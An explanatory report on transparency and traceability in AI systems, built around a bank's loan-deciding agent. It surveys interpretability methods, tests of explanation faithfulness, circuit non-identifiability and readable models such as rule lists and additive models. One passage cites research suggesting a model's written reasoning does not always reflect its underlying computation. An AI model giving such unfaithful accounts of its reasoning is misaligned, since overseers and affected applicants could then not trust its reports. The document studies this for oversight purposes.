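# Transparent AI architectures and traceable decisions: what is feasible and what research is needed

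## What an AI system would have to show to be transparent and traceable

Engineers, regulators and members of the public want transparency and traceability from AI systems that make or prepare decisions. A system is transparent if people can understand how it works in general. A decision is traceable if someone can reconstruct which data went into it, what the system computed and wrote, and what the system then did. A trace is any record or reconstruction that links a decision to what produced it.

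People have wanted AI systems to explain their decisions for nearly as long as the field has existed. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, followed rules that people had written, so when a doctor asked why it gave a piece of advice, it could print the chain of rules behind it. Most current AI systems contain no such rules. They are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observed that much of the recent progress in AI came from techniques of this kind, which people find hard to inspect. Research on making such systems understandable is called interpretability or explainable AI.

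Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. An applicant asks to borrow 20,000 euros. The agent reads the form and three payslips, writes several paragraphs of reasoning, queries the bank's customer database, finds a missed payment and declines the application. The letter to the applicant gives a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason.

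### Two properties that come apart

If the bank keeps everything, including the exact model, the application, the reasoning text, the query and its result, and every number the network computed, it can replay the refusal step by step. The decision is then about as traceable as a decision can be, but still nobody at the bank can say how the network treats people with irregular incomes or what it will do with the next applicant.

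A system can also be transparent without being traceable. If a bank scores applicants on a printed card that adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment, any clerk can understand the system. But if the bank throws away the completed cards, or changes the points without recording the change, no one can establish why a particular applicant scored 41.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel refines the distinction by separating three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the procedure a program follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure, and run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including its actual hardware and data. She argues that a person can have any of them without the others. In one of her examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of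 balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. Someone who understood the analysis program perfectly would never find that error by reading the program, because the fault occurred during one particular flight.

Traceability is closest to Creel's run transparency, but most writers on the subject define it more broadly. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) includes how a system was built and for what purpose. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who argue that accountability requires following data across technical and organisational boundaries, and that inspecting the model alone is not enough. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes nearly the same distinction as the one between the bank's logs and its scorecard. Its companion report on agents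 treats auditability (authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did) and legibility (people can understand it) as separate principles and lists separate engineering work for each.

Standards bodies define traceability more narrowly. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), treats it as the degree to which separate items can be linked to each other, such as a requirement and the task that fulfils it. These links don't show whether the items themselves are sound, so the bank could have a flawless trace of an unfair refusal.

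### How a language model produces an output

At the core of the loan agent is a language model, a neural network that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, every token position has a running state, and each layer adds something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as an equation, which in words is:

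state after the layer = state before the layer + attention's contribution + the feed-forward part's contribution

Attention brings in information from other positions, so when the model is about to write its verdict, it can use a payslip figure from hundreds of tokens earlier. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication converts the state at the last position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If "decline" scored 3, "approve" scored 2 and every other token scored far lower, the probabilities would be about 73 and 27 per cent. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for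 the next one. The model produces its reasoning, the database query and the refusal letter this way.

Unless the bank sets the software to always take the top-scoring token, the random draw of tokens can give the same application different wording on a second run, and occasionally a different verdict. A record that leaves out the draw may not be enough to reproduce the refusal.

The network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the numbers it learns in training and keeps fixed in use, so they are the same for every applicant. Activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input, so they are specific to this applicant's file. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a model with 61 layers, a state of 7,168 numbers and 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion to process any one token. Reading all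 the weights at one per second would take about 50,000 years. A loan file of 3,000 tokens would produce well over a billion activations, even counting only one list of 7,168 numbers per token and layer.

Size is only part of the difficulty, because engineers did not write the model's behaviour directly. They wrote a training procedure that repeatedly adjusted the weights so that the model predicted its training text better, and that process produced the way the model now handles a missed payment. No line in the file of weights corresponds to a lending policy. Creel notes that a learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and engineers can understand the first thoroughly while having little idea of how the second works.

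The parts of a network are also hard to label. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes polysemanticity, in which individual units encode several unrelated things at once. A unit that responds to missed payments might also respond to tennis scores, and an inspector could not tell from its weights which of the two it contributes to a given verdict. Each layer adds to the same running state, so many such contributions accumulate before the model produces a token. Creel says that someone with an image classifier's weights and input could in principle follow every neuron's response through to the final label, but would still not know why the network got the answer right or how much each neuron contributed. Similarly, a bank with perfect logs of an ordinary language model could follow the computation behind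 a decision without knowing why the model reached it.

### The questions a full trace would answer

For the refused loan, a full trace would have to settle six questions. The methods that researchers have proposed each reach some of them.

| Question | In the loan case | Methods that can address it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the system ran? | The model, its instructions and settings, and the state of the database that day | Operating records |
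| Which inputs mattered? | The payslips, the missed payment, perhaps the postcode | Fully readable models and decisions in code, directly; for other models, changing an input and running the system again |
| Which internal considerations counted? | Whether the network computed something like "unstable income" and used it | Models with named internal concepts; sparsely connected networks; analysis of ordinary trained networks; written reasoning, as indirect evidence |
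| What did the model write? | The paragraphs of reasoning, the draft letter | Operating records, provided that they keep the reasoning text |
| Which training data shaped the decision? | Past examples that made a refusal more likely | Training-data attribution |
| What did the agent do? | The database query, the entry of the refusal, the letter | Operating records; program code, for the steps that it carries out |

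Operating records cover half of the list and need no advance in the science of neural networks, but they do not show how the system got from its input to its verdict. A log shows that the postcode was in the file. To find out whether it made a difference, someone has to intervene, which means changing an input or an internal part on purpose and measuring how the output changes. The bank could run the application again with another postcode and everything else the same, several times because of the random draws. A changed verdict would show that the postcode mattered for this applicant, but not how the network used it.

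Some methods answer a question about a system by changing the system. Suppose the bank stops using the model to decide applications and instead uses a few lines of code that reject anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Anyone reading the code can then see which inputs and considerations decided the case. But the language model may still read the income figure off the payslip, and every question in the table remains open for that step.

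### Built in, or added afterwards

Engineers can make a model's behaviour understandable in two ways. They can build the model so that the parts a person reads are the parts it computes with, which makes it transparent by design, also called "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable. Or they can apply a separate method to a finished model to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. Gao and colleagues count a method as intrinsic when the readable components are part of the computation itself, so that modifying them directly changes the output. In a loan model of this kind, a clerk could set the component labelled "missed payment" to zero and see what decision the model gives without it.

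LIME, a well-known post-hoc method, feeds a model variations on a single case and fits a much simpler linear model to the outputs. Creel describes its use in medical diagnosis, where doctors had avoided accurate systems that gave no reasons. LIME gives them reasons, but these are properties of the linear model, not of the diagnostic system. Gao and colleagues call the distance between an explanation and the real computation the fidelity gap, and they also find it in methods that use the network's internals. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in the activations, can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more recognisable features, reproduce those activations only approximately. Interventions on internal parts give firmer results, but each result is small, and researchers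 struggle to combine them into an account of the whole model.

A network designed to be transparent by representing things in human terms may lose some capability or need extra labelled data. Gao and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They are optimistic that recent designs can keep most of the performance, but some of the methods they review have not yet shown this. Codebook Features, for example, forces a network's internal states into combinations of entries from a learned list, and its published results come from relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks.

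If the bank rents its model from a supplier, it cannot change the architecture and may not be able to see the weights or activations. It can still vary the inputs, read the model's output and keep good records.

### Faithful, complete enough and usable

Whatever its source, a trace must be faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output and does not merely sound plausible. It must also be complete enough for its purpose and usable by the person who receives it.

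Faithfulness comes first because an unfaithful explanation can do damage. The National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations led people to trust a system more, and to risk relying on it too much, even when the explanations gave them no meaningful new information. Readers could easily make this mistake with the loan agent's reasoning text. It is fluent and mentions debt and income, so most readers will take it for the reason. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that such text does not always reflect the model's underlying reasoning. Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful mostly by intervention. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) points out that before any test, the answer has to exist somewhere in the system. If nothing in the bank's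 process preserves the link between a payslip and a verdict, even a well-presented explanation of that link is at best an approximation.

How complete a log must be depends on what its reader needs to find out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of agent systems and their documentation, found many detailed logs that helped developers reproduce failures but were much less useful to anyone else. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message but omit whose request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message and who can retract it. Storing everything is a poor remedy because detailed logs expose private records and credentials to people who don't need them.

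MYCIN shows that an explanation can be accurate and still hard to use. Its printout followed the rules the program had actually applied, and users came to trust and understand the system better, but it was a poor explanation by ordinary human standards. The National Academies committee describes the extreme form of this fault as a long account of the system's entire thought process, with more detail than the listener wanted and sometimes in terms the listener does not understand.

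The definition of transparency therefore has to include the reader. For Brännström and colleagues, a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that it can answer the questions that role entitles them to ask. They developed this definition while studying a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A rejected candidate wants to know why they were rejected, a recruiter wants to know how the tool produced the scores, and an auditor needs to know whether all candidates were treated equally.

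Like the candidate, a refused borrower needs the few facts that decided her case, in plain words, so that she can correct an error or contest the outcome. Standard tools do not readily supply these facts. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that in a live deployment in regulated finance, none of the agent frameworks produced, without extra infrastructure, a record of each decision adequate for the notice a lender must give a rejected applicant. One deployment is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the finding is consistent with what *When Agents Act Unwatched* found in agent logs generally.

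Engineers want different information, usually after a system does something unexpected, and they can work with raw detail that would be useless to the borrower. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) studied people who build systems out of several cooperating language models. One participant said that developers tend to think about transparency once things stop going as expected. Another valued step-by-step traces because they let people jump to the spot they need.

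Someone investigating an incident needs to know the order of events and have some assurance that nobody has edited the record. The Singapore guidance therefore calls for deployers to keep logs that reveal tampering, and for developers to record the plans an agent rejected as well as the one it followed.

A bank examiner looks for patterns across many applicants, and her needs are hardest to meet when several agents share the work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a lending scenario in which one agent records a preliminary debt-to-income ratio of 32 per cent, another records a higher verified ratio, and no entry connects the two. The logs do not show any agent opening data on a legally protected characteristic, such as race. The examiner still cannot confirm that such characteristics played no part, because she cannot reconstruct the steps from the first figure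 to the decision.

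## How to test whether an explanation is true

Researchers mainly use four tests of whether an explanation is faithful. They delete the part of the input named in the explanation, change something inside the network, run the explanation method on a network with random weights, or try the method on a network whose mechanism they already know.

### Deleting the named words

Suppose an explanation attributes the loan refusal to three words in the applicant's file: "missed", "payment" and "March". With the complete file, the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.90. An auditor removes the three words, runs the model again and gets 0.35. She then restores them, removes three words at random and gets 0.80. Removing the named words lowered the probability by 0.55 and removing random words lowered it by 0.10, so 0.45 of the fall depends on which words she removed, not just how many. A single random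 draw could include important words by chance, so she should repeat that step many times. If random removals often lowered the probability to 0.35 too, the explanation would have failed the test.

She can also do the reverse, keeping only the three words and deleting everything else. If the probability stays near 0.90, those words are enough to produce the refusal. Researchers score both tests, calling the score for removing the named words comprehensiveness and the score for keeping only them sufficiency. High scores don't prove that an explanation is true. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that one can inflate both scores without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

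The main flaw of deletion is that it creates inputs unlike the ordinary text the model was trained on, such as "the applicant a in". The broken sentence may therefore cause some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.35. Random deletions only partly correct for this, because the named words may matter more to the sentence's grammar than the randomly deleted ones. The auditor could replace "missed" with "made", which keeps the grammar intact, but she would then also be testing the effect of the new word.

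A developer can remove much of the problem during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learns by filling in tokens hidden at random during training. The model has therefore been trained on inputs containing a marker for "no information at this position", and an auditor can use that marker to blank out words.

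Deletion can also miss a real cause. If the missed payment appears in both the file and the customer database, removing one mention leaves the other, and the probability may hardly change.

### Changing something inside the network

The standard internal test is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs. In the loan case, the auditor first runs the model on the real file, which it declines, and saves the activations. She then runs it on a copy of the file without the missed payment, which it approves. In the third run, she uses the real file again but overwrites one internal part with the value it had in the approved copy. If the explanation is that this part carries "missed payment", she should predict an approval before she sees the result.

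If the verdict does change, the part was necessary for the refusal. To test whether it is also sufficient, she puts the value from the declined file into the approved one and checks whether the model now declines. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, just as either of two smoke alarms can wake a family without the other. Networks contain similar backups, and later layers sometimes compensate when a researcher switches off an earlier part, so a part that fails the necessity test may still have caused the refusal.

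*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers remove 18 neurons (single units in the feed-forward parts of the network), it answers "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24. If they remove 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, that probability is 0.91.

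Yavuz then tested how much such a result shows, using smaller models and other groups of neurons. In one experiment, a model chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin, the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers, by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The group therefore passed the usual test. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the margin barely changed, because their activations were nearly constant from question to question. The model relied on these neurons whatever the question, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about a particular answer, such as Paris. An auditor who only switches components off could easily mislabel one like this "missed payment".

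In another experiment with two-step questions like Goodfire's, Yavuz recorded the activations of 12 neurons on the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied them into the model as it processed the full question. Across three small models, the answer then began with the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 26 of 32 cases, and random neurons never had this effect. The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group reversed the model's preference, two non-overlapping subsets could each reverse it alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. This is one researcher's preprint on models with at most 1.7 billion weights, but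 it shows why a successful removal does not establish that "these 18 neurons produce the answer."

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out one task. Researchers test whether it is sufficient for that task by running it without the rest of the network, and seemingly minor choices in this test can change the result. According to Makou and colleagues, most studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected parts, even those outside the proposed circuit. They found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in their experiments.

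### Scrambling the weights

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because they had tested many locations without correcting for chance hits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining AI systems produce similar findings. It argues that the natural equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it learned must be false.

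In the best-known early check of this kind, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. They found that the maps could still look plausible after they had randomised the classifier's weights. A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot show what the model learned. Later researchers applied probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods to random networks and also obtained plausible results.

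*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a small demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version with random weights and trained a probe on its activations. The probe could still partly tell positive from negative, because even a random network produces different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", and the probe itself can learn the difference.

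An auditor can test an explanation method statistically by applying it to the trained network and to 20 copies with randomised weights. By luck alone, the trained network would give a stronger result than all 20 copies 1 time in 21, or just under 5 per cent of the time. She can also randomise only some of the layers, or use a copy from partway through training, to see which stage of learning the result depends on. None of this requires retraining the model. Passing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is true, because a result can depend on the learned weights and still misdescribe them.

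### Using a network whose mechanism is known

Researchers can test an explanation method by training a small network to follow rules they chose, then checking whether the method finds those rules. A laboratory can check a blood test in a similar way, using a sample it prepared itself.

As a control for a larger study, Makou and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial task with two cues. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy whatever followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of pairs. Training does not guarantee that a network will use different components for the two rules, so the researchers first switched off parts directly and confirmed that it did in six models. Their circuit-finding method then detected the difference in those models.

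That result gives some reason to trust the method when it finds no difference elsewhere. But the test used small models with two sharply distinct rules, and a bank's language model may have hundreds of overlapping heuristics for reading a payslip.

The control also depended on knowing which components each rule used. Knowing only what a network computes would not have been enough, because networks can compute the same thing in many ways.

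### Several incompatible explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation for how XOR is computed, a task in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first is true. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then output 1 if either is true. They counted 56 such methods within the limits they set.

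Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every possible circuit. When run on their own, 85 different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logical step that fitted its activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two of the recipes and searching for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match passed only if changing a step in the recipe and changing the matching neurons gave the same output every time. They found 159 ways to match the steps to neurons that passed, including some for each recipe. The two recipes go through different steps, so the strictest test available supports conflicting explanations of how this network computes XOR.

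Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the evidence is consistent with more than one value, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. When they widened the hidden layers in their experiments from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

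No one can list every circuit in a large language model in this way, and the researchers accept that such models might behave differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same problem. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some circuits with little in common must produce almost identical final scores. If the top answer leads by a clear margin, those small differences do not change it. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that a careful researcher would come across them.

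### What an auditor can still claim

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same description. The test used GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, on a simple grammatical task. After "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom handed a ticket to", the model should continue with "Anna". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard description.

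Two descriptions picked at random differed 73 per cent of the time. The most common description placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about the size of the circuit. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. So the circuits contain some information about the model, but too little to support a regulatory filing.

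Makou and colleagues reply most directly, arguing that circuits can look different and do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in their connections, yet they worked on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, a core that most conditions shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. On this view, conflicting diagrams are not worrying, because they differ only in minor details.

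Mahale tested whether circuits found by different methods were interchangeable and found that they were not. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This figure needs some caution because a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small gave the right answer only about half the time. Agreement beyond chance was also close to zero for large, accurate circuits, though these made few errors to compare. The result is compatible with that of Makou and colleagues, who kept their method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Analysts who agree on a procedure in advance may well get equivalent circuits, but an auditor would then have to justify the procedure.

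Others question whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care that another explanation would work equally well. This is reasonable for someone repairing a fault, but less satisfactory for a borrower who wants to know whether the bank refused her because of the missed payment or because of something else that usually accompanies it.

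Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because many incompatible explanations remained in the XOR experiments after the researchers selected for simplicity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions, which can separate explanations that agree on the first few tests. If several remain, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes describing a network by the eigenvalues of an operator that represents its computation, and claims to prove that these are unique and recoverable from limited data. Even if the proof holds, someone would still have to translate the eigenvalues into reasons.

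An auditor can still verify some claims. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) separates claims that one example can prove from claims that require ruling out every alternative. She can certify that some circuit of at most 20 parts is enough for a behaviour by producing one. To certify that no smaller circuit is enough, she has to rule out all the smaller ones, which soon becomes infeasible. Questions about inputs are also safer, because the result of rerunning the application with another postcode doesn't depend on which circuit she believes in.

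### Whether people understand the system better

Testing whether an explanation helps its reader requires experiments on people. Suppose the bank shows one group of clerks a set of applications with the model's verdicts, and a second group the same cases with explanations added. Both groups then predict the model's verdicts on new applications. If the second group does no better, the clerks have not learned how the model behaves from the explanations. In a harder version, some of the verdicts are wrong, and the bank counts how many each group overrules. Helpful explanations should make clerks more willing to accept correct verdicts and less willing to accept wrong ones.

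A questionnaire asking clerks whether they trust the system or feel they understand it would not detect this. The kind of system the National Academies committee warned about would do well on the questionnaire but badly in the experiment.

Size is one likely obstacle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites empirical studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components. The median circuit in Mahale's study had 200 connections, for a task a child can do. Models designed to be readable from the start also need human testing. Gao and colleagues found no widely accepted way to measure how interpretable these models are, so researchers mostly report substitutes such as sparsity. But even a network with few connections can be polysemantic.

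### How organisations evaluate transparency in practice

Most published methods for evaluating transparency use none of these tests. Karanxha and Ofem (2025), in *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to July 2025, that proposed or applied such a method. They sorted the studies by main instrument:

| Main instrument | Studies |
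|---|---|
| Checklist | 9 |
| Qualitative assessment, such as expert judgement of scenarios | 5 |
| Output of explanation tools such as LIME | 4 |
| Survey | 4 |
| Composite index | 3 |
| Weighted score | 2 |
| Rating scale | 1 |

A checklist can show that a bank keeps logs and gives applicants a reason, but not that the reason is true. The four studies that rely on explanation tools have a related problem, because they treat the tools' output as evidence of transparency when that output itself needs testing.

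Only 6 of the 28 studies involved stakeholders in the evaluation, usually once, through interviews, surveys or workshops. Two of the surveys asked about perceived transparency, trust or understanding, which does not test whether people could predict the system's behavior or catch its errors. One study reported that users became more anxious when given information without enough context.

The review is also of little help to a bank choosing among these methods. Comparison with other frameworks scored lowest of Karanxha and Ofem's five quality criteria, at 46 per cent of the maximum. Nineteen studies referred to legal or ethical frameworks, but only four linked specific requirements to the evidence and scores they used. Karanxha and Ofem stopped each search after ten irrelevant results in a row, so they may have missed some work. Most of the methods they found assess a system at a single point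 in time, so the result may no longer apply once the bank updates its model.

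## Models simple enough to read in full

Some models are so simple that they need no separate method to explain them. Anyone who has the model and an applicant's data can redo the whole calculation by hand. These models work on tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column has its own meaning, such as income or the number of missed payments.

### Rules, trees and points

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The complete model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

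An algorithm called CORELS learned this list from Florida court data by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list could take far too long to be practical. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking each one, and it found the best list in under a minute.

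In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question or to a decision. CART, the classic 1984 algorithm, chooses the questions one at a time without considering the tree as a whole. Rudin warns that such methods may use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. Newer algorithms optimise the whole tree. Rudin (2025) reports in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that they find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

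A scoring system adds whole-number points, like the printed card in the earlier bank example. One of Rudin's examples uses five yes-or-no items to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 adds a point and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9 per cent, while a score of 2 corresponds to 73.1 per cent. Doctors have written hundreds of such cards by hand, but choosing good items and points is difficult. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying before an algorithm helped him finish.

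### Adding up curves

In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. That is often wrong, since the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model, or GAM, instead learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here f₀ is a baseline, xᵢ is the value in column i, and fᵢ is the curve for that column. Each curve can be plotted on a sheet of paper, and a clerk can read from it how much that column contributes to an applicant's score.

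Suppose the bank's model calculates the log-odds of approval, the natural logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. A total of 0 means 50 per cent, and a negative total means less. The baseline is −0.5, the applicant's income contributes +0.8 and her missed payments contribute −1.4:

−0.5 + 0.8 − 1.4 = −1.1

The formula 1 / (1 + e^1.1) converts this total to a probability of about 25 per cent. The bank approves applications above 50 per cent, so it refuses this one.

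That arithmetic is the complete explanation, because the model computed nothing else. The clerk can also see what would have changed the result. Without the penalty for missed payments, the total would be +0.3, or about 57 per cent, and the bank would have approved the loan. With the penalty, income would have to contribute more than 1.9 for approval, and she can check the curve to see whether any income does. The sum does not show that the 1.4 penalty is fair, but the applicant or a regulator can see the figure and dispute it.

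A plain additive model cannot represent a missed payment that matters less for someone with a high income. An extended version adds terms for pairs of inputs:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If the pair of income and missed payments contributed +0.3, the applicant's total would rise to −0.8, a probability of about 31 per cent. The reader needs a surface or contour map for each pair as well as a curve for each column. The best-known models of this kind are explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which build their curves from many small decision trees. Neural additive models instead use a small neural network for each column.

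### The case for readable models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models like these instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She says a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten.

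A simpler model can closely match another model's outputs and still mislead people about how that model works. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. The simpler model could have predicted the scores well using an input that COMPAS never had.

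Her other objections are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge could see that omission at once in a readable model but may not know about it in COMPAS. On the Florida data, the three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

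Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She concedes that readable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies have little reason to give away a model they could license. But she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. One of her examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

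### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the best achievable. If the best loan model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the bank will tolerate one percentage point more, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21 per cent of the time.

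If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. For example, many curves close to a jagged income curve give nearly the same predictions, and some of them are smoother. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes this precise by imagining the set filled with separate balls of similar models. If every complex model has a simple one close by, each ball contains at least one simple model, so a larger set, which fits more balls, contains more simple models. The argument fails when no simple model can approximate the complex ones.

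The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. Two loan applicants may submit identical files, yet one repays and the other loses her job and defaults. No model can predict that difference from the files, and a complex model fitted to such differences will mostly learn accidents of its training data. Simpler models lose little accuracy by leaving these accidents out, so many models end up about equally good.

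The argument is weaker when the input determines the answer. Rudin's example is a photograph of a chair, which always contains a chair. She places computer vision and language processing in this category and accepts that very complex networks dominate both. The bank's task includes both kinds of problem. A simple model may do well at predicting repayment, which is noisy, but the case for using one is weaker for reading the income figure from a scanned payslip.

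Even for noisy problems, the argument shows only that an accurate simple model is likely to exist. It does not guarantee one or show how to find it. A function can also be mathematically simple and still hard for a person to read.

### How much accuracy they give up

The most demanding recent comparison is by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*. They selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and tested 16 types of model. For each dataset they calculated how much lower the best method's error was than each other method's. These are the averages for four methods after tuning:

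| Method | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (opaque) | 7.8% |
| XGBoost (opaque) | 9.4% |
| EBM (readable) | 15.0% |
| Random forest (opaque) | 15.9% |

The percentages are relative, so if an EBM had an error of 0.200 on a dataset, a 15 per cent gap would put the best method at 0.170. The standard is strict, because the best method varies by dataset and even the overall leader fell 6.4 per cent short. Still, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was clearly ahead. Judging by the published ratings, it would beat an EBM on about four datasets in five.

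Readable models did better in other studies. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of datasets for predicting quantities, though the opaque models as a group still did better.

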